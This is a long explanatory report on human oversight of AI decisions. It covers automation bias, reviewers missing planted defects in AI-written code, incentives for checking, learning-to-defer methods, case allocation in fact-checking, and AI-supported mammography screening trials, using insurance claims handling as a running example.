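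Other facts in the data fit either explanation. Death rates and the share of scans on which radiologists diagnosed a clot stayed about the same after the tool arrived. By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected none of the tool's findings, but this may not reflect blind acceptance, because a typical radiologist read about five of these scans a month and so would have seen only about seven positive findings a year. The most sceptical 5% of radiologists rejected about 65% of findings at first, 30% by the second year and about 50% by the fifth, so deference did not simply grow with time. The vendor also improved the tool's interface during these years, and fear of being sued over a missed clot may have made radiologists more willing to agree with the tool.

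### Work that looks finished

Text and code from current AI systems are usually complete, fluent and neatly laid out, whether or not they are right. Sánchez suspects confident language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. The nearest evidence is about code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its work without much thought. Several said they stopped checking after a run of good results. One recalled that a made-up reference "snapped me out of it".

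The researchers then had 36 people write short Python functions with an AI coding agent whose output the researchers controlled. Each person did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent defect and one with a visible defect. A silent defect broke one of the written requirements but passed the automated checks. A visible defect made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. Participants' code had to pass the checks before they handed it over, and they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

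The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one.

Reviewers did more than run the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 of these, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40, they examined a risk that the requirements raised, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could expose the defect. They did not recognise what the evidence meant in five cases, recognised the defect but failed to fix it in four, and repaired it in the remaining 26. Two more repairs came from people who found the problem without a targeted test.

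One task shows why a generic check fails. The function had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds. The agent's version ignored refunds but still gave the right total on the supplied example. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should come to zero, but she first had to suspect that refunds might be handled wrongly. A handler who rereads a well-written claim summary has the same difficulty, because nothing in the summary points to the policy exclusion it leaves out.

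More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than other participants. Success rates also ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the refund task, so the overall 39% is a poor guide to code in general. Because every silent defect came in tidy code that passed its checks, the experiment cannot show how many more defects people would have caught in work that looked rough.

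Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure made people more alert. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible one, participants fixed 12 of 24, or 50%. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11, or 9%. The researchers say a single success may restore people's trust, but call this evidence suggestive because the second figure comes from only six people.

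Participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before the visible one. If a visible failure raised alertness and the effect then wore off, success should have returned to about 39%, not dropped to 9%. Chance, or something about those six people, probably explains part of the difference, which is another reason for caution.

### Checking after a reliable partner

People often put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, which psychologists call social loafing. The equivalent with machines is effort crowd-out, the drop in a person's effort when a machine has already given an answer. It is hard to detect because a reviewer can complete every step of a check without thinking much about what she sees.

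In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to inspect 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and bad soldering. About half worked alone. The rest double-checked boards with defect marks supposedly made by a robot but actually placed by the researchers. The marks were complete on the first 240 images, but on the last 80, five defects were left unmarked. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five defects, while those double-checking found 3.3.

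Both groups uncovered about 90% of each image, took about the same time and said they had worked hard. Cymek and colleagues conclude that the students who followed the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what it revealed.

The low-prevalence effect could explain the result equally well. Students working alone saw a defect in roughly one of every four images throughout the session, while those who followed the robot went through 240 images before the first unmarked defect appeared. The evidence is also weaker than the reported p-value of 0.029 suggests, because that value is consistent with a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would probably have given a value above the usual 0.05 threshold.

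Under full supervision, the reviewer normally sees the AI system's answer before checking it. In 2024, Cymek ran two experiments to test whether seeing the earlier answer matters when both inspectors are human. The second inspector could not see the first inspector's marks in experiment 1 (blinded inspection) but could in experiment 2 (nonblinded inspection). Cymek compared first and second inspectors with people working alone, but she tested the two arrangements in separate experiments and so did not compare them directly.

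Knowing that somebody else was checking the same images did not significantly change inspectors' effort or results when the inspection was blinded. Two inspectors together found 71% of the Es, while one alone found 40%.

In the nonblinded experiment, Cymek showed second inspectors the marks of a scripted, very reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds per image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors and 7.6 seconds for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was significant. In the last quarter, the marks stopped and everybody had nine Es to find. Second inspectors found 3.1 on average, people working alone 3.2 and first inspectors 4.0, but none of these differences was significant. Second inspectors made clearly fewer false alarms than people working alone, with 0.4 each over the whole session compared with 1.6.

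So a second inspector who sees the first one's work does not always detect much less, and she may make fewer mistakes of her own. But Cymek had found a much larger loss in an earlier nonblinded experiment, in which people did quality control in a simulated chemical plant alongside two other jobs. Second checkers who saw a reliable partner's verdicts checked much less and missed more defects. Cymek suggests that the competing jobs explain the larger loss. In a proofreading experiment, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors when the first was highly reliable, but not when the first was careless. Most claims handlers have other work waiting and use an AI system that is usually right, so their situation is closer to the chemical plant than to the search for Es.

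### What a check is worth to the reviewer

Cutting back on checks may also be a rational choice. Let c be what a check costs the handler in time and effort, e the AI system's error rate and d the chance that she finds an error if she checks. If she earns a reward R for each error she catches, a check brings her e·d·R on average. Checking is worth her while only if this is at least c, which means

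R ≥ c/(e·d)

Suppose she values the effort of a check at A$5 and finds 60% of errors. When the AI system is wrong on 10% of claims, the reward for finding an error has to be at least A$83. When it is wrong on 1%, the reward has to be ten times as large, A$833, which is more than three times the value of a A$250 food claim. If she also finds only 40% of errors because they are rarer, the reward has to be A$1,250.

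If the insurer can pay handlers only for the errors they catch, its total bill does not rise. For 1,000 claims, sixty rewards of A$83 and six of A$833 both come to about A$5,000, although the six larger rewards buy a tenth as many corrections. But the insurer has to confirm that each correction was right, or a handler can earn more by changing correct recommendations.

Many employers instead pay for accurate results, and then the total does rise. A handler who approves everything unread is as accurate as the AI system, which is right on 99% of claims. Checking every claim would let her correct another 0.6%, so the bonus for each correct decision has to be large enough that the extra bonuses from those corrections compensate her for all the checking. The bonus is again A$833, but now the insurer owes it on nearly every claim. Fining her A$833 for each missed error would give the same incentive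 and cost the insurer far less, but few people would take the job.

As AI errors become rarer, a reviewer can accept the AI's work without checking it and run less risk of being caught, so the payment needed to prevent this grows in inverse proportion to the error rate. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high". A firm may then reasonably delay adopting a better AI, run it without review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

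The same summary recommends AI systems that are predictably strong on some tasks and predictably weak on others. Under the formula, this predictability lowers the required reward. Suppose an AI system makes ten errors in 1,000 claims. If they could be anywhere, the handler faces an error rate of 1%. If all ten fall among 100 claims of a known type, she can check only those, where the error rate is 10%, and the required reward drops back to A$83.

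These calculations count only money and effort, but many nurses, engineers and claims handlers check carefully because they care about the result. Even so, other work competes for their attention, and a participant in the coding experiment explained that "these tasks felt low stakes". *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that research on over-reliance has focused on how individuals think and what information they see, and has often overlooked the metrics, rewards and accountability rules they work under.

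Those rules can also reward agreement with the AI. When Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists that the AI result would stay in the patient's file, the radiologists recommended unnecessary CT scans for 86.0% of the healthy patients the AI had wrongly flagged, compared with 80.5% when they were told the result would be deleted. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged, for legal reasons, to follow up an AI finding they doubted.

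### Can a worse AI system make a better team?

The economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans proposed in 2020 that AI quality and human effort may be substitutes, so people try less when the AI system improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua made a simple model of this for recruitment. A recruiter can follow the AI system's signal without effort, or spend effort C studying the application and be sure of the right answer. A correct decision is worth 1 to her. If C is 0.1, studying is worth 0.9 after subtracting the effort, so she studies only applications where the signal leaves her less than 90% sure.

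A more accurate AI system makes the recruiter in Dell'Acqua's model more than 90% sure about more applications, so she studies fewer of them and any errors among the rest get through. Every decision is right if the AI system's signal is worthless, because she studies every application, or if it is perfect, because she doesn't need to study any. In between, some decisions are wrong, and over part of that range improving the AI system makes the final decisions worse. Accuracy with a worthless signal is perfect only because Dell'Acqua assumes that studying an application always leads to the right decision. He notes that with fallible recruiters the team would do less well when the signal is worthless, but accuracy could still fall over part of the range as the AI system improves.

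He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a software job only on the candidate's mathematical ability. He had made the applications from an international survey that included a maths test, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked without AI. Each of the others received recommendations from one of three systems, which were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and he told them how accurate their system was. All the recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

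Recruiters whose system was 75% accurate made more accurate judgments than those whose system was 85% accurate. They also spent longer on each application and were less likely to accept the system's recommendation automatically. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. Dell'Acqua assigned the systems at random, so this is much stronger evidence than a comparison between workplaces that use different tools.

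Inattention may not fully explain the result, though. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the better system would have been right about 85% of the time, so either the recruiters with the weaker system did better than that, or some of those with the better system overruled it when it was right. The result also does not justify buying a worse AI system in general. If a system is right 99% of the time, people using a weaker one would have to be extraordinarily careful to make up for its extra errors.

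### Planted errors, feedback and answering first

Weapons are rare in luggage, so airports add fake ones to some X-ray images. An insurer could similarly plant wrong recommendations among its claims. If 10 in 1,000 are wrong already and it plants another 50, the error rate the handler faces rises from 1% to 6%, and the reward needed to make checking worthwhile falls from A$833 to A$139. The insurer also knows where the planted errors are, so it can measure what share she catches and pay her for them without an audit. But it would have to withdraw any she missed before they affected a customer, and a handler who expects more errors may also make more false corrections.

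The evidence that planted errors would help reviewers of AI work is weak. Cymek explains why airports use them but did not test them. In the coding experiment, participants fixed about 40% of the silent defects that came after a visible failure in the same round and 39% of those that came before one, so a reminder that the AI system can fail does not seem to be enough by itself. Planted errors might still work if they are frequent and if reviewers find out which ones they missed.

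The evidence for feedback is somewhat better. Between the two rounds of the coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants went beyond the compulsory check about as often as before (about 92% of the time in the first round and 91% in the second), but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. One participant said that the results made him suspect a trap, a suspicion that is more likely in a laboratory than in an office. Everybody received the feedback, so practice could also explain the gain. Average confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5, so participants did not learn from the feedback to recognise when they had missed something.

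Training and better displays are cheaper to introduce. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received some deliberately wrong suggestions from a chatbot still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists missed 33.0% of cancers in patients the AI system had wrongly called normal. They missed 20.7% when boxes marked the areas the system found suspicious, even though these patients' X-rays had no boxes. Bernstein and colleagues think the boxes on other images may have left the radiologists more attention for those without. But the radiologists always did the session with boxes last, after seeing the same X-rays three times.

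A reviewer can also give her own answer before she sees the AI system's, so its suggestion can't affect her search. Inspectors in Cymek's blinded experiment, which used a similar arrangement, showed no loss of effort. However, an E counted as found if either inspector marked it, and the pairs made almost twice as many false alarms as people working alone. When two answers about a claim conflict, somebody has to choose between them. If the handler chooses, she may cling to her own answer, as many of the clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' data did.

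If claims handlers decide every claim before seeing the AI system's answer, they use up the time the system was supposed to save. An insurer could reserve this step for expensive claims, or for a random sample to measure how often handlers and the system disagree when neither has seen the other's answer.

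## Deciding which cases go to the machine and which to the person

An insurer that cannot carefully review every claim can let an AI system settle some claims alone and give handlers the rest. To divide them well, the insurer needs to know how likely the AI system is to be right about each claim and whether a handler would do better.

### From an estimate to a decision

The AI system first gives each case a score. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) used GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2024, to judge whether statements were true. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they asked it "True or False" about each statement and divided the probability of "true" by the combined probability of "true" and "false". If "true" got 0.72 and "false" got 0.08, the raw score was 0.72/0.80, or 0.9.

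The next step is to calibrate the raw scores against outcomes, because a raw score of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of such statements are true. Agarwal and colleagues sorted 41,969 statements with known answers into 200 bins by raw score, and replaced each raw score with the share of statements in its bin that were true. If only 78% of the statements scored around 0.9 were true, their new score was 0.78. Calibration hardly changes how the statements rank by likelihood, but it turns the scores into usable probabilities. An insurer would need a large set of past claims with verified outcomes to do the same.

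The last step is a threshold rule. Let θ be the calibrated probability that a statement is true. An AI system deciding alone answers "true" if θ is above one half and "false" if it is below, so it is right with probability max{θ, 1 − θ}. Let V(θ) be the probability that a person who sees θ gets the answer right. The person should decide when

V(θ) > max{θ, 1 − θ}

When the AI system gives a statement an estimate of 0.81, it is right about 81% of the time. People who saw that estimate were right about 79% of the time, so the AI system should decide. At an estimate of 0.5, the AI system is only guessing, but people were right 62% of the time because they could look things up, so a person should decide. In this experiment, people did better than the AI system whenever its estimate was between 0.33 and 0.69.

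The earlier test, whether review lowers the error rate, should be applied separately at each level of the model's confidence. GPT-4o was wrong on about 27% of the statements overall, but that average combines statements on which its confidence was very high with others on which it was very low. People improved on GPT-4o only where its error rate was above roughly 31–33%.

A perfectly rational person who could see an AI system's estimate would never do worse than the system, because she could always copy the estimate. Automation raises accuracy here only because people under-rely on the machine, giving its output less weight than its accuracy warrants.

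The rule also leaves out the cost of the person's time. If a check costs A$5 and a wrong decision costs A$250, a handler has to be at least two percentage points more accurate than the AI system to be worth asking. Cases just inside the thresholds would then go to the machine as well.

### Testing the rule on fact-checkers

Agarwal and colleagues tested this in two stages, using statements drawn from Wikipedia, 65% of them true. In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements online. They saw GPT-4o's calibrated estimate for each statement and could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. The researchers used their answers to derive the curve V.

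The researchers used the curve to design several ways of dividing the work and to predict how accurate each would be. In September 2024 they tested them on 2,000 new people. Each person judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements, in random order. The table shows the results, with the AI system working alone for comparison.

| Who decides | What people see | Correct | Human time per statement |
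|---|---|---|---|
| People, always | No AI estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, always | The AI estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People, always | One of three AI signals (low, middle or high) | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | The AI estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | No AI estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI, always | – | 73.3% | None |

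This is a rare direct comparison between case allocation and something close to full supervision. Automating the cases where the AI system was confident and showing people its estimate on the rest was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than having people decide every case with the same help, and 1.6 points more accurate than the AI system alone. Both differences are well beyond chance. The comparison with full supervision is inexact because people who decided every case saw a probability and gave their own answer, while a claims handler usually receives a finished recommendation to approve or change.

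The times in the table are averages over all statements, counting zero for those that the AI system decided. Under the best arrangement, people received about 45% of the statements and spent about 44 seconds on each, much the same as before, so the time saved came from giving them fewer statements.

Once the confident cases were automated, showing people the AI's estimate made almost no difference to accuracy (74.9% compared with 74.7%, well within chance). The remaining estimates were all fairly close to one half, so they gave people little information. When people had to decide every statement, the estimate raised their accuracy by 3.5 points, and a simple three-level signal helped just as much. An organisation that must keep a person in every decision therefore has good reason to show the AI's estimate, while one that can automate the confident cases may not need to.

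The predictions from the first stage were all within 1.6 points of the results, so an organisation could measure one curve and use it to compare many arrangements without running an experiment on each. The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she sees, which was not quite true. People without AI help scored 68.9% instead of the predicted 67.3%, probably because the statements on which the AI system was confident were also somewhat easier for people.

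People did worse than an estimate they could see mostly because they trusted their own research too much. In the first stage, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI system would add only 0.1. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI system's estimate was certain than when it was close to a guess, but this drop in effort had only a modest effect on accuracy.

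In an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, radiologists showed the opposite pattern. They discounted the AI system but did not overrate themselves. The thresholds of 0.33 and 0.69 therefore apply only to these participants and this task, and claims handlers would need their own curve.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that exaggerating estimates to counter under-reliance, for example by telling people that a statement is certainly true when the estimate is 0.75, would help only while people took the figures at face value. Accuracy would rise to 74.7% during that time, compared with the 73.5% predicted for honest estimates, but would fall to 73.3% once people learned what the figures really meant.

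More elaborate ways of combining the AI estimate with the person's own answer would not have helped much either. A statistical model that used both reached 75.3%, compared with 74.9% for simple allocation.

### What changes when the AI system improves

Agarwal and colleagues used the same curve to make a forecast for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026. They asked Sol to judge 5,000 of the statements with web access, and combined its estimates with the accuracy of the people from 2024. Sol alone was right on 86.4% of the statements. They predict that the best mixture would be right on 86.7%, with people deciding 13.9% of the statements instead of 45.5%.

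Most of the benefit of involving people disappears because Sol is rarely close to guessing, and most of the statements it would pass to them are near the edge of the range where they do better than Sol. If people took 44 seconds per statement, as before, checking their share of 1,000 statements would take about 1.7 hours and yield three or four more right answers. That could be worth it for important decisions but not for trivial ones.

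If people had to decide every case with Sol's help, their predicted accuracy would be 83.0%, 3.4 points below Sol alone. Full supervision therefore loses more than case allocation when the AI system improves, because under case allocation people can then decide a smaller share of the cases.

Nobody has tested these forecasts on people working with Sol. The forecasts assume that people would respond to an estimate of 0.8 from Sol as they did to one from GPT-4o. Sol's estimates were also coarser, since it had to state a probability and often appeared to round it. The answer key also has mistakes. When the researchers examined 20 of the statements on which Sol was marked wrong, they attributed 12 to a wrong or ambiguous key. Sol's real accuracy is therefore probably well above 86.4%, and some of the statements left for people may have no clear answer.

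### When people choose what to hand over

In the fact-checking experiment, a rule divided the work based on the AI system's estimate. People could instead keep the cases they feel sure about and pass the others to the AI. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, tested delegation in both directions and found that it improved performance only when the AI delegated to people.

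According to the working paper for that study, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019), the two main experiments had 902 participants and used 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals. For each photograph, the participant chose among ten labels, each illustrated with 13 example pictures. The AI system was Inception v3, one of the best image classifiers of its day. In some conditions people could pass a photograph to the AI system, and in another the AI system could pass photographs to people.

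When the AI system delegated, the two together did better than the AI system alone, even if the person was poor at the task. When people delegated, the combination did not beat the AI system, because people lacked metaknowledge, the ability to judge what they themselves knew. They kept some photographs they would get wrong and handed over others they would have got right. Dislike of algorithms was not the reason, since participants seemed to appreciate the help and tried to use it sensibly.

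The researchers also taught participants to do the task themselves if they were certain and delegate it if they were not. Participants followed this rule consistently, but it helped only slightly. *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI*, a summary of the experiments, explains that people often misjudged the difficulty of the hard photographs. It adds that people could in theory have beaten every other arrangement if they had delegated well.

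Agarwal and colleagues' participants had a similar weakness. People who overrate their own knowledge will ignore good advice and also keep cases they should hand over. An AI system can be overconfident too, but its developers can calibrate its confidence scores against thousands of outcomes. Few employers have a comparable record of how sure each claims handler was and how often she was right.

The rule participants learned is attractive because it requires no knowledge of the partner. Passing on a case you would get wrong cannot make the result worse. But the rule can send too many cases to a weak partner. In the fact-checking experiment, an AI system that was only 75% sure of a statement should still have kept it, because people would have done worse.

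### Training a system to defer

The threshold rule treats all cases with the same estimate alike, but a handler may be excellent at judging burst pipes and poor at judging stolen bicycles, even when the AI system is equally unsure about both. Learning to defer uses the details of each case to predict whether the handler or the AI system is more likely to be right. David Madras and colleagues introduced the problem in 2018, and *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) supplied the training method that much of the later work builds on.

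The system has a classifier, which answers, and a rejector, which decides whether the person should answer instead. Ideally, the rejector passes a case to the person when the person is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best answer. Nobody knows either probability exactly, so the system has to learn from past cases that include both the right answer and the person's answer.

Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more possible answer. A system that can say "pay" or "refuse" gets a third option, "ask a handler", and divides a total score of 1 among the three. For each past claim, training tries to minimise

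−log p(right answer) − h · log p(ask a handler)

where p is the score given to an option, and h is 1 if the handler got that claim right and 0 if she didn't. The first term rewards the system for giving a high score to the right answer. The second rewards it for deferring, but only on claims that the handler got right. Because the scores have to add up to 1, the options compete.

Suppose that for a certain kind of claim "pay" is right 70% of the time and handlers are right 80% of the time. With enough data, the scores settle at 0.39 (0.7/1.8) for "pay", 0.17 (0.3/1.8) for "refuse" and 0.44 (0.8/1.8) for "ask a handler", so the system defers to a handler. If handlers were right only 60% of the time, the scores would be 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the system would pay the claim itself.

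A simpler approach is to train the classifier by itself, train a second model to predict when the person will be right, and compare the two. But the classifier then uses part of its limited capacity on cases that the person will handle anyway. In 200 simulated problems with very simple models, Mozannar and Sontag's method was 6.4 points more accurate on average than this approach. That result came from a version that left out the right answer for any training case the person had got right. Without that change, the two approaches performed about the same. On photographs, with a simulated person of average skill, their method scored 96.3% and the simpler approach 95.1%. The two performed similarly on offensive tweets. Joint training seems most useful when the model is too small, or the data too scarce, to learn the whole task.

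The tweet results also showed that allocation can make decisions less fair. The classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English at a rate 23 percentage points higher than other tweets. For the simulated person, the gap was only 3 points. When the simpler approach divided the tweets between them, the gap grew to 45 points. An organisation therefore has to check the combined system for bias, even if it has already checked the AI system and the staff separately.

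Researchers have since extended learning to defer to cases with several experts, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces this work. Most of these methods assume that an expert's accuracy stays the same all day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) drop that assumption in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*. Their system learns how a person's accuracy usually changes over a session, tracks whether she was right on recent cases, and sends her fewer cases as she tires. On a photograph task, accuracy was 0.9 to 3.3 points higher than with a system that ignored time.

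The people in that test were simulated, although their accuracy was based on the records of three real annotators. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, though the smallest could have been due to chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the usual pattern of accuracy over time. Removing the feedback on recent answers reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 points, so an employer might get most of the benefit from a timetable without tracking each worker's mistakes.

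Experts can also be busy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can pass questions to a small group of experts who work through a queue. The model should defer when its accuracy at a given level of confidence is below 1 − M/L, where L is the loss from a wrong answer and M is the full cost of adding a case to the queue, including the delay to other cases. If a wrong decision costs A$250 and the queue is short, so that M is A$5, the insurer should send handlers every claim on which the AI system is less than 98% accurate. If claims from a storm fill the queue and M rises to A$50, the threshold drops to 80%. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, which makes both thresholds too high for real handlers.

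### Confident mistakes that nobody sees

Case allocation depends on the AI system's estimates much more than full supervision does. A reviewer who opens every claim has some chance of noticing a mistake the system made with high confidence, but under case allocation she never sees that claim.

Suppose an AI system estimates a 0.95 probability of being true for each statement in a group, but only 57% of them are true. The threshold rule leaves them to the machine, which gets 43% wrong. The curve from the fact-checking experiment suggests that people shown an accurate estimate of 0.57 would get about 36% wrong.

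Such a group can go unnoticed even when the estimates are well calibrated, because calibration is a property of averages. If 50 of 1,000 claims with an estimate of 0.95 are invalid, the estimate is correct for the 1,000 as a whole. But if all 50 are among 100 claims submitted with invoices from one dishonest repair firm, the AI system is wrong about half of that firm's customers and pays all 100 claims without a handler looking at them.

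A common way to measure a language model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times, on the theory that consistent answers are more likely to be right. Saketos and colleagues point out that a model can also repeat the same mistake, so their system uses experts' answers to learn how accurate the model is at each level of agreement. But the system gets an expert's answer only when it defers to one, which is a problem because it can't check the model's accuracy on the other cases.

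Suppose the model is right 70% of the time at some level of agreement, and the system should defer whenever accuracy is below 90%. The model has a 34% chance of getting the first three checked answers right. A system that relied on the raw success rate would then estimate the model's accuracy at that level as 100%, stop deferring, and never get the evidence that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower bound on accuracy, so the system keeps deferring until it has seen enough correct answers. For comparison, an ordinary 95% bound would require 29 correct answers in a row before accepting that accuracy was above 90%.

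The system that tracks tiredness has the opposite problem, because once it stops sending cases to a person, it can't detect that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring to the person just to gather feedback. An insurer could similarly send handlers a random sample of the claims that the AI system would have settled alone, and use the results to check whether the system's estimates were still calibrated.

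Unfamiliar cases are harder to guard against. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can recalibrate when the mix of cases changes slowly, but a new type of fraud may cause harm before there are enough outcomes to recalibrate. The experiments described here provide little evidence about this danger because they drew their test cases from much the same pool as the cases used for calibration or training. Mozannar and Sontag also describe cases that a person can judge only because she has information the AI system lacks, so the system has to recognise that it should defer without having that information.

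The fridge photograph that arrives from three addresses is one such case. If the AI system examines each claim separately, all three may look ordinary and receive confident estimates. A random sample would probably miss them too. An insurer can reduce the risk with fixed rules that override the estimate, such as sending any claim from a new supplier or above a certain amount to a handler, but it has to think of those rules in advance.

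### When people get only the hard cases

A good allocation rule gives people the cases on which the AI system does little better than chance, and many of these are hard for people too. Under the best arrangement in the fact-checking experiment, people were right on roughly 64% of the statements they received, while the AI system would have been right on only about 60% of the same statements. The AI system was right on about 84% of the statements it kept, and a manager who compared that figure with the 64% might wrongly conclude that the people should be removed from the process. To judge handlers fairly, an insurer has to compare them with the AI system on the same claims.

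Removing the easy cases also changes how people judge the rest. Agarwal and colleagues consider a policy that automates only statements the AI system rates as likely to be true, with an estimate above 0.58, and leaves the others to people without showing them the estimates. If people judged the remaining statements as they did when these were mixed with all the others, they would get 61.2% right. The researchers' method predicts 65.3%, because people would know that the likely-true statements had been removed and would be more suspicious of the rest. The researchers did not test this policy, but the gap between the two figures shows why an insurer should not assume that claims handlers will perform on a new mix of claims as they did on the old one.

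The change can also work against people. In the experiment, participants judged only eight statements under each arrangement and saw the correct answer after each one. Claims handlers would face difficult claims all day, often without learning how they turned out, which is closer to what worried Bainbridge, and Dekker and Woods. An experiment of roughly an hour or less cannot show whether people would stay accurate on the hard cases for months.

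## Evidence from breast screening and driving

Participants in the fact-checking experiment had little at stake beyond a small bonus. Breast screening and driving provide larger tests, where the outcomes are cancers and crashes. In both fields, some organisations have a person oversee everything the machine does, while others let the machine do part of the work alone.

### Fewer readers for low-risk mammograms

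Many European screening programmes have two radiologists independently read every mammogram (a breast X-ray). The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI system could pick out the mammograms that need a second reading. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

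In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women), compared with 262 (5.0 per 1,000) under standard reading. Radiologists in the AI group also did 44% fewer readings (61,248 compared with 109,692). The share of healthy women called back for more tests was almost the same in both groups.

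A screening programme can find more cancers without missing fewer dangerous ones. So Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard double reading group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes this as 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out a 20% increase, and it narrowly did so. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the programme correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

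Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but the calculation includes only cancers that doctors diagnosed at screening or in the following interval. There were 420 of these in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours. Chance may explain some of the extra 65. The rest must be cancers that standard reading would have found at a later round, or cancers that would never have made the woman ill. Treating the first kind earlier may save lives, but treating the second kind only does harm. Sánchez notes that MASAI measured neither deaths nor overdiagnosis, the detection of harmless cancers.

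A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, as Gommers pointed out in remarks quoted by HealthDay. The trial therefore tested where to direct human attention, not whether a machine can own a case. It also removed most second readings at the same time as it added marks to the images. The marks and scores presumably account for the extra cancers found, since removing a reader cannot increase detection. But nobody knows how many more cancers the second readers would have found.

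The results also depend on the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and the newer one to 93.5%, so under MASAI's rule an upgrade would send more of the cancers to two radiologists. Both versions also gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found. The AI system and the radiologists evidently miss somewhat different cancers, which is why combining them is useful. But a radiologist who looked again at a high-scoring scan might still not see the cancer.

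### What radiologists find in scans tagged as normal

The German study PRAIM is larger but not randomised. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed the examinations of 461,818 women, which 119 radiologists read at 12 sites. The AI system came from the Berlin company Vara, where Bunk is chief technology officer.

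Vara's system tagged 57% of examinations as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it used a "safety net" in which the radiologist read the images first and saw an alert only if she called them normal. Having people answer before they see the machine's suggestion takes little extra work this way, because they reconsider only when the two strongly disagree. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, accepted 1,077 and found 204 cancers as a result. Eisemann and colleagues believe that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers.

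Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and they recalled about the same share of women for more tests. These figures depend on a large statistical adjustment, because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software. Some used it for scans tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Before adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Eisemann and colleagues tested several methods on simulated data to find one that corrected the bias, but MASAI is still better evidence that radiologists find more cancers with AI support.

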